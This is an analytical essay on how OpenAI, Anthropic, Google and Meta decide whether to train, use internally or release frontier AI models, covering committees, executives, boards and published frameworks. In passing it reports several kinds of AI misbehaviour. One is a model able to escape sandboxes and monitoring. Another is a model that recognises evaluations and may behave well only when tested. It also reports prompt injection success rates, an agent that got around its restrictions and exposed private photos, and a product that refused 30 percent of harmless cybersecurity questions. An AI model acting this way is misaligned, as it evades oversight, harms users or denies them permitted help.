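There is also a way around the conditions, because the SAG considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges ordinary safeguards. A rival's carelessness can therefore make a release look more acceptable without OpenAI invoking the clause, and OpenAI then has no duty to announce that the comparison influenced the result.

### The board committee's power to halt a release

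The SSC gained a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, reviewed the plan and agreed on terms with the company before it went ahead.

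Under those terms, the SSC remains a committee of the foundation's board. It can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

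This gives the committee a power to decide that it lacks under the April 2025 framework, where the SSC reviews decisions and only the full board can reverse them. OpenAI has been slow to update its documents. The Frontier Governance Framework, published seven months after the agreement, still referred readers to the April 2025 appendix for details of how OpenAI governs releases. OpenAI (2026), announcing that document, also described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Staff who followed the reference would find an account that gives the committee less power than the agreement does.

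OpenAI automatically presents material changes in the governance framework to the SSC and publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk, rather than the SSC. Neither arrangement replaces the monthly report of 2023, which covered the models themselves, not the rules about them.

### The reorganisation of 2026

The quality of the decision depends on the people who prepare the evidence. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that identified, forecast and measured dangerous abilities and possible catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded this team at the end of July. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian account of that report, the team's head,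 Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February and was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). These three subjects are the framework's tracked categories. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams each answer for a subject. The dispute is over whether this arrangement still amounts to a preparedness team. Either way, OpenAI broke none of the rules in its April 2025 framework, because that version gives the team no duties.

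Research and safety also share an executive. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Several people had left by then, including Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety work.

The argument for combining the two functions is that safety staff get involved earlier. A separate team that receives a finished model can do little but approve or delay it, whereas a specialist working alongside researchers can object to a training method before anyone has spent months on it. OpenAI said in August that it was building in safeguards earlier in development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An executive in charge of both functions can also make researchers wait. When OpenAI held up training that summer, Glaese said people could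 not proceed with their workloads until the runs met the new requirements.

Reporting to Glaese makes the safety staff less independent. If they want another month of tests and her researchers would miss a deadline as a result, she has to decide between two groups that both answer to her, and the chief executive may hear only her conclusion. He would be more likely to hear about the disagreement itself if safety had a separate chief. But the old preparedness team was never fully independent either, since its members also worked for Altman. The head of safety can now veto training runs, which is more formal power than that team ever had.

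Constantin's own objection is that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. This may be the more serious objection, because some dangers involve more than one subject. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine its defences against every other risk. A cybersecurity lead and a biology lead could each write a sound report and both miss this. Jain and the SAG can connect the findings, provided that the reports contain the relevant information.

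### The unfinished rewrite and the post of November 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the plan more mildly, as an intention to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by 18 November.

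The delay matters most for Critical models. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. By August 2026, it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. This may have been the right response, but OpenAI had not published a Critical standard that outsiders could use to judge it.

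In the meantime, OpenAI has added procedures outside the framework. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that researchers must now link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI describes safety reviews from training through to release, while the 2025 framework concentrates on release. The earlier reviews extend the framework's coverage, especially for models that never leave the company.

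The post is vaguer about who carries out these reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under the April 2025 framework, the SAG must review the reports on every deployment within its scope. The looser wording could reflect the larger number of decisions, since a group of executives can't examine every training job. Read literally, it would also let the staff who made a determination choose whether the SAG sees it. The post doesn't repeal the framework, so the duty to review releases presumably still stands. For training and internal use, OpenAI has not published a list of which determinations must go to the SAG before work continues.

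## Anthropic's decision chain: two executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whereas at OpenAI the chief executive decides with advice from a committee. The RSO carries out Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks. The two executives report their decisions to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects part of the board. In one kind of case, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

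Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The company rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be in force. It covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and AI that automates research. It has no separate category for cyberattacks, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds odd.

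### How a Risk Report gets approved

Anthropic makes its main assessment in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months and not with each new model. A report covers every model the public can use. It also covers any model in internal use that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Staff describe the tests, the safeguards and the residual risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The report then goes through four steps:

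1. Specialists inside the company assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead.
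4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the LTBT.

Anthropic's directors receive the criticism along with the decision, so they can read the objections themselves. This is an improvement on OpenAI in 2022, when directors relied on Altman to tell them what the joint safety board had approved. But Anthropic's directors see the objections after the two executives have approved the report, and Anthropic sets no waiting period before the plans go ahead.

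The report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026 describes its models as of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 30-day gap is the longest that version 3.4 allows, and Anthropic had added that allowance only in July. thezvi remarks that a month-old picture would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems quite old.

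Anthropic also included a review of the report by its model Claude. According to thezvi, the review raised a concern he shares, that a company that knows which signs of misalignment it will measure may improve the measured results without improving the model. It's awkward to have a model review a report on its own trustworthiness, though criticism that counts against the model is easier to believe than praise would be.

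Each Risk Report must also review what has changed since the last one, and in August this review revealed a serious lapse. Anthropic had been running classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests, since May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts.

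Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, therefore went through the procedure while an important safeguard was off for tens of thousands of people. If the specialists who drafted the report didn't know this, the two executives could not have learned it from the draft. In August Anthropic also changed one of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low". thezvi, who had doubted that Risk Reports would be useful, now credits the company with disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld.

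### Putting a new model to work inside the company

Anthropic can start using a model internally well before the next Risk Report. If it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can keep using the model in the meantime. The next Risk Report must explain how staff made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

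The August report describes a review that Anthropic carries out before it starts using a model internally. According to thezvi, this review is much shorter than the later ones and consists mostly of discussions among the key people. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier snapshots of the model, because the final version has only just been finished. As an extra precaution with an unreleased model it calls Model 2, Anthropic started with a limited deployment in places with better controls.

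thezvi is glad that the review exists but questions the order. If internal use is the most dangerous stage, he suggests, the main review should come before it. Anthropic's practical reason for a short review is that staff learn a great deal by using a model, and they can't have that evidence beforehand. This works if a fuller review follows before release. Anthropic intends to use Model 2 only internally, however, so there will be no release to review. Its short initial review and the next Risk Report have to do all the work.

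### When the case depends on competitors

Two executives can approve a decision to proceed if they can argue that the risk from Anthropic's own models is acceptable in itself. If the argument that Anthropic's models add little marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the Risk Report.

In the report, staff must then also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and set out the benefits of continuing. They must describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

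OpenAI's rule for the same situation requires a public acknowledgement and safeguards somewhat stronger than the competitor's, but it gives the board no vote. Anthropic's rule is stricter about who decides. The argument that everybody else is doing it is the most open to abuse, and the rule stops the people under the most pressure to use that argument from using it.

The rule's weak point is that Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a "major role", and so whether the rule applies. The natural candidates are the two executives who would otherwise decide alone. If the absolute risk is rated low, their case also doesn't need to mention competitors at all. In August, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", while thezvi inclined towards "medium" and noted that neither term has a strict definition. A higher rating could make the executives' case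 depend on competitors and so require two more approvals.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the rest of the staff

Besides sharing final approval of Risk Reports, the RSO has six listed duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, comply with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it assigns enough resources
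- receiving and dealing with reports that somebody has broken the policy
- interpreting the policy where its application is unclear

An official with the RSO's duty to oversee resources might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had no such person to turn to about its computing power. But combining the RSO's duties could create a conflict of interest, because an RSO who had approved a release would also be the obvious person to judge a complaint about it.

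Anthropic's policy lets staff report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names to one of several recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, the options must include a board member. The policy doesn't require this for a complaint about the chief executive, to whom the other executives presumably report. The board does receive a quarterly update on all reports, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns. In a February 2026 update to its reporting rules, which Anthropic (2026) published in March, the company added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

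Employees can report only the problems they know about. At least 200 employees receive the Risk Report without redactions, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Before July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance was entitled to the full text. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. Those are good reasons to limit access, but a fixed minimum of 200 becomes a smaller share of the staff as the company grows. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chooses the 200. If most of them worked on the models under review, the readers best placed to object would also have a strong interest in proceeding.

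### Outside reviewers

Anthropic says it wants to make outside review of Risk Reports a regular practice, but it requires a review in only two situations. The first is when the LTBT asks for one. The second is when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge the conclusions.

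Reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, with redactions only for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The executives have normally approved the report before the reviewers see it, so the reviewers can embarrass the company but cannot stop it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

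METR, an evaluation organisation, reviewed a section of the February report even though Anthropic had not found that any model crossed the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence. But METR warns that AI might substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this could also add to the danger. It also recommends improving Anthropic's surveys of how employees use its models, with a larger sample, different framing and finer-grained answers.

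These criticisms are useful because surveying a company's researchers is an obvious way to find out how much AI is speeding them up, and a small or badly worded survey could easily miss a change. METR reviewed the report twice, once as it stood on 27 April and once taking account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was evidently still revising the report about two months after first publishing it. If the criticism led to the changes, the review improved the record of the February decision but came too late to affect the decision.

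About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures. This reviewer doesn't assess whether the decisions were right, so Anthropic could pass even if it followed the procedures and approved a dangerous model. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy and found that one set of tests had finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

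### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. Longterm Wiki (2026) compared a description of the trust with that announcement and confirmed that it is a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of particular beneficiaries. It had five members with no financial interest in the company. Its special Class T shares give it the right to elect directors. Anthropic planned to increase the number of seats in stages, so that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

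The trust's powers in the safety procedure itself were modest until April 2026, when version 3.2 of the RSP gave it three more. It can now demand an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, external reviewers need its approval, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. It can also declare a public report too heavily redacted, which triggers a mandatory review if the report covers a highly capable model. It has an equal say with the board over any case that depends on marginal risk.

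Under the RSP, the trust cannot block an ordinary release or reverse one that the two executives have approved. The board must consult the trust about changes to the policy but does not need its agreement. If the trustees lost confidence in the chief executive, they would have to act through the directors they elect, who would need to be willing to confront him. OpenAI's directors could not make Altman's dismissal last, so even a trust that elects most of the board may find it difficult to remove a chief executive.

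The trust did not request an external review of the August report, and thezvi thinks it should at least request one next time. This would take the trustees little effort and give them an assessment from outside the company.

### February 2026: from a promise to pause to conditions about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), version 2.2 (2025), describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy defined levels of ability and the protections each level required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. This promise stayed in the RSP until February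 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic moved up a level, to ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. For models that automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security against such attackers, among other measures. It says it can't commit to meeting the standard it recommends alone.

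Instead, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
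| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

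Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to build highly capable models, and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic isn't in the lead, so the first commitment doesn't apply. The careless competitor can't show that it has contained the risk, so the second doesn't apply either. No commitment in the table would then require Anthropic to delay, although commercial pressure is probably strongest in this situation. If Anthropic cited its competitors to justify going ahead, it would still need approval from the board and the LTBT.

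The burden of proof has also shifted. Under the earlier policy, staff who wanted to proceed had to show that the safeguards were adequate. Now anyone who wants a delay under the first two commitments needs clear or strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safety work. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgment. Since April it has also stated that it may pause in other circumstances, but it isn't required to.

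The definition of "highly capable" has also become important, because meeting it triggers the two commitments to delay and mandatory external review. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling the pace means making two years' worth of progress in one. If effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power, had been multiplying by 9 each year, it would have to multiply by about 81 (9 × 9) in a single year.

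Anthropic clarified this threshold in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, a model would not cross it just because AI had made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, if the actual pace was steady or falling. The company argues that such a trend will probably continue rather than accelerate out of control. On an internal test that asks models to diagnose problems its researchers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, according to thezvi. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

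#### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main justification is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

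Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One of his original aims was to make developers work urgently on protections. A company that had publicly said a certain model would be unsafe to train without certain safeguards would have a strong reason to get them ready. Anthropic thinks this worked in the past and wants to keep the effect through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of ambitious goals on which it grades its own progress. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Both goals were fairly easy to meet, and Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects. The goals are not binding, so missing one would embarrass the company but wouldn't delay a model.

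thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. He identifies flexibility as the basic design principle of the new version. In his later review of the August report he says what he thinks is lost: the original idea was to agree in advance that if a certain thing happened, the company would respond in a certain way. A company rushing towards a release will find reasons why a threshold shouldn't count this time, so he wants it to honour its thresholds even at some cost and even when they seem silly. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, and he thinks Anthropic's release decisions have so far been good ones.

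The earlier versions were less firm than this criticism might suggest. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may well be right, but thezvi warns about changes like this one, made just as a rule is about to matter.

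Anthropic has a good case that an unconditional promise to pause could make the world less safe, but that case doesn't require putting the burden of proof on those who want a delay. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause as the default and let the board and the LTBT suspend it once they concluded that competitors' conduct made a pause pointless. The rule on marginal risk does something similar, but only after somebody has acknowledged that the argument depends on competitors. The choice also affects other companies because, as GovAI notes, policies of this type have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

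### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

Anthropic writes that the chief executive and the RSO "will make the ultimate determination" on a Risk Report, but it gives no rule for breaking a tie. The most natural reading is that both must agree, which would give the RSO a veto that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. The RSO's separate duty to approve deployment decisions and authority to interpret the policy both support this reading.

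If the chief executive wants to release a new model and the RSO refuses, the model should stay unreleased. But if they disagree about a model that customers are already using, nothing in the procedure takes it off the market while they argue.

The directors might not hear about either dispute. The report and the internal criticism must go to them only after both executives have approved the report, and in a deadlock they haven't. The RSO could go to the board or raise the matter at one of the LTBT's regular briefings. If the chief executive released the model anyway, any employee who knew could report a breach of the policy. Each of these routes depends on somebody deciding to speak up, as the engineers at Thiokol would have had to when NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed.

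The RSO is also a member of staff, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses them. If the chief executive can replace an RSO who refuses, the veto holds only as long as he is unwilling to use that power. Anthropic could fix most of this problem with two short rules. One would count a disagreement between the two executives as a refusal and send it to the board and the trust within a few days. The other would require the board's consent to remove an RSO.

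## Google and Meta: safety review inside large product companies

OpenAI and Anthropic at least say in their published rules which office makes the final decision. Google divides the work among several bodies and doesn't name the members of the one that approves its models. Meta leaves the decision to an executive. Google and Meta also put their models into products that billions of people already use, such as a search engine, a browser or a messaging app, so they have to review each product as well as the model.

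### Which of Google's bodies approve and which advise

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Products built on the models go through separate reviews. Three councils also work on safety, or did in 2025:

| Body | Authority | Who is on it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | Not named |
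| Application reviews | Review each product; Google doesn't specify who gives final approval | Central risk experts, plus forums for particular applications |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews and advises | Co-chairs in 2025: Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, senior director of responsibility |
| AGI Safety Council | Recommends safety measures | Led in 2025 by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist |
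| AGI Futures Council | Recommends on long-term questions | Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet |

The Responsibility and Safety Council's authority is the hardest to determine. In a report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Google (2025) called it Google DeepMind's governance body. The council reviewed early ethics and safety assessments to guide teams during a model's development, and later reviewed test results. Google wrote that the council's decisions "inform releases", which suggests that it gave advice on releases but didn't make the final decision. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also describes the council as advising research and product teams. Its advice was presumably hard to ignore, because the chief operating officer co-chaired the council. In its 2026 description of its governance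 forums, Google mentions neither this council nor the AGI Safety Council, and it doesn't explain whether the Launch Review forum took over their work.

According to Google's description, Alphabet's directors are involved in AI safety only through the AGI Futures Council, which discusses topics such as spreading the benefits of AGI, technical safety priorities and international standards. The council could influence how much Google spends on safety over several years. Google gives it no role in deciding whether to release a particular model, whereas OpenAI's board committee can halt a release.

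Chrome shows why a product needs its own safety review. Gemini can do more harm when it controls a browser than when it only gives advice, because it can spend the user's money. When Google gave Gemini that control, Chrome's developers added a second model that blocks actions the user didn't intend. They also required the user's confirmation before Gemini makes a payment, posts on social media or uses a password. The reviewers of a general-purpose model can't plan such protections for every product that will use it. But when model reviewers and product developers share the work, each group may assume that the other has dealt with a risk.

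### The unnamed body that accepts a safety case

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's policy on severe risks. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed in late July. It sets two kinds of capability threshold. A model at a Critical Capability Level could cause severe harm without safeguards. A model at a Tracked Capability Level, which Google introduced in this version, could cause significant but less than severe harm.

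If tests show that a new model has reached the critical level for cyberattacks, staff develop safeguards, try to break them, and assess the residual risk. They must also add a safety case, which isn't required for a model at a tracked level. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" determines that the residual risk is acceptable. If staff later make a material change to the safety case, they must send it back for review.

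Google doesn't identify this function, but for a public release it is most likely the Launch Review forum. Google requires the same approval for high-risk internal deployment of models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control. There is no obvious candidate for this role, since the forums in its *Progress Report* either review launches or give long-term advice. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google doesn't require this approval before internal use, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with malicious employees.

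The unnamed function has considerable discretion. It can allow a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without the usual capability assessment. When it considers a misuse risk, it can also take into account that Google's model would add little risk because another company's is equally capable and less well protected. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge lowering its safeguards for that reason, and Anthropic needs its board's approval to rely heavily on the argument, but Google has neither requirement.

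Version 3.1 also adds a three-sentence section on governance, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, lacked. In it, Google states that it has a comprehensive governance structure and has allocated responsibilities across the organisation, including legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. A GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the governance section thin because it doesn't explain who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, or what happens when teams disagree. The reviewer also objects that Google promises to involve outside experts only "as needed", without specifying when that would be or what they would see.

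The omissions matter most when a safety case is borderline. A safety researcher who thinks the case is too weak can't tell from the framework whom to persuade, or whether one unconvinced reviewer can stop the release. Google may have detailed internal rules on both points, but outsiders haven't seen them and can't check whether Google follows them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a release before its safety documentation

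Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and opened it to free users of the Gemini app within days. Google had not yet published a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Critics said it came too late and contained too little about tests for dangerous abilities. In August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments on openness it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks, including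 by outside testers.

The late card doesn't show that Google skipped any tests. The dispute was mainly about what counts as a release. Google treated an experimental version as a trial, for which the model card could be published later. But a trial that anyone can join exposes the public to much the same risks as a full launch, and for three weeks outsiders had no way to judge those risks. Google's report to the OECD, dated 22 April, said that it published model cards "regularly" but didn't promise to publish them by the day of release.

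A body with authority to approve releases could have prevented the dispute by withholding approval until the card was ready. Google's reviewers either did not consider publication part of their job or accepted the delay. Google doesn't publish its reviewers' reasons, so outsiders can't tell which.

### Meta's two decision-makers

The current version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk run the process, and the Director reports to the Chief AI Officer.

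Staff first compare a new model with similar models to predict what it will be able to do. They usually test it without its safeguards, and the two executives use the results to rate its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. The rating determines which protections the model needs. Once these are in place, staff assess the remaining risk. The relevant research or product teams review the assessment, and reviewers from other functions join them "as needed". One of the two executives then approves the model or asks for more tests or safeguards.

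Meta is inconsistent about whether the Chief AI Officer must approve a model's release. It writes in its description of the decision that the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director will make it, but in the section on accountability that a model is released with the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under the first wording, the Director could release a model alone, and a product team that the Director had turned down could ask the Chief AI Officer instead. Neither wording gives the Director a veto, although the Director is responsible for carrying out the risk assessments.

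Meta has little oversight above these two executives to catch a mistake. Its board oversees "product and regulatory compliance", but the framework gives the board no specific role in decisions about a model. An internal governance team periodically reviews risk practices. Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. All reports will ultimately go to the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director, so an employee who thinks the two executives wrongly approved a model would be complaining partly to them. Anthropic must let staff take complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

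### Muse Spark

Meta used this process for Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. On 8 April, Meta presented the framework together with a safety report on the model in its announcement *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The published copy of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, which may be the date of a revision.

Meta rated the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons because its tests could not rule out that the model would substantially help an attacker. After adding refusals and monitoring, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. It describes these safeguards only in part, arguing that full disclosure would weaken them.

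The added protection made the assistant less useful. In one test, Muse Spark on its own refused 11 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions, while the finished assistant, in its default mode with all its safeguards, refused 30.3 percent. Meta publishes both numbers but doesn't explain who decided that the higher refusal rate was acceptable, or whether product staff objected.

The executives also had to decide how far to trust the tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. Such a model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the launch decision.

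Meta names the Chief AI Officer and the Director as the key decision-makers on the risk rating. They consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, which led to "alignment on deployment scope" and a sign-off on the rating. Meta doesn't state in the report which executive gave the final approval to release, and the framework's wording also leaves this unclear.

### The delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on X that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), a Telugu-language report, reproduces the post. He offered the delay as evidence that a company can slow down by itself, at a time when other AI executives were calling for the industry to slow down together.

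Muse is a product, an agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel through a user's own accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, a Reuters report. Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) explains that it runs on the model Muse Spark. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) mistakenly describes Muse itself as a model. Meta therefore delayed the agent while Muse Spark was already powering Meta AI.

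Meta had a good reason to treat the two differently. For the Muse Spark report, it tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. On one standard test, these attacks succeeded against Muse Spark 11.7 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta treated most of its agent tests as a baseline for the future because Meta AI could not yet act through a user's connected apps. Muse can, so the weakness would matter a great deal there. It may have been a reason for the delay, though Meta hasn't said so.

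Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company had put off the launch in April to make Muse more secure. By September it had "hit the minimum bar we needed to", he said in Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*. Meta had added a separate agent that monitors what Muse plans to do and sometimes makes it ask for permission. Employees were still reporting serious faults in the week of the launch. One described an agent that got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private photos. Shah conceded that nobody could promise there would be no mistakes.

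The delay is evidence that Meta will give up several months of a product's sales to make it safer. It says less about how Meta would handle a catastrophic risk, because users quickly notice and complain about an agent that leaks their photos. Zuckerberg and Shah also left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the decision:

- They did not say who ordered the delay, who ended it, or whether anyone disagreed.
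- They did not say what the minimum bar was, or which tests Muse failed in April and passed in September.
- They did not say whether the Chief AI Officer or the Director took part. Leaked photos fall well short of a catastrophe, so the decision may have belonged to Meta's company-wide launch review, about which the framework explains very little.
- Zuckerberg wrote that Meta already uses independent evaluators in several areas, but he did not name them or say whether they had tested Muse.

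In April, Meta had also promised additional reports if it deployed Muse Spark in a substantially different context. An agent with access to a user's email and money surely counts as one, but neither man mentioned a new report.

### An approving committee or a deciding executive

Releases at Google and Meta suggest, though two cases prove little, that the standard a company applies affects its speed more than the number of people applying it. Google's reviewers evidently didn't delay Gemini 2.5 Pro over its missing model card, while Meta, which relies on executives for its model decisions, delayed Muse for months. A single executive should be faster than a committee, which has to meet and agree, but most of the time before a release goes into testing and safeguards, which both arrangements need.

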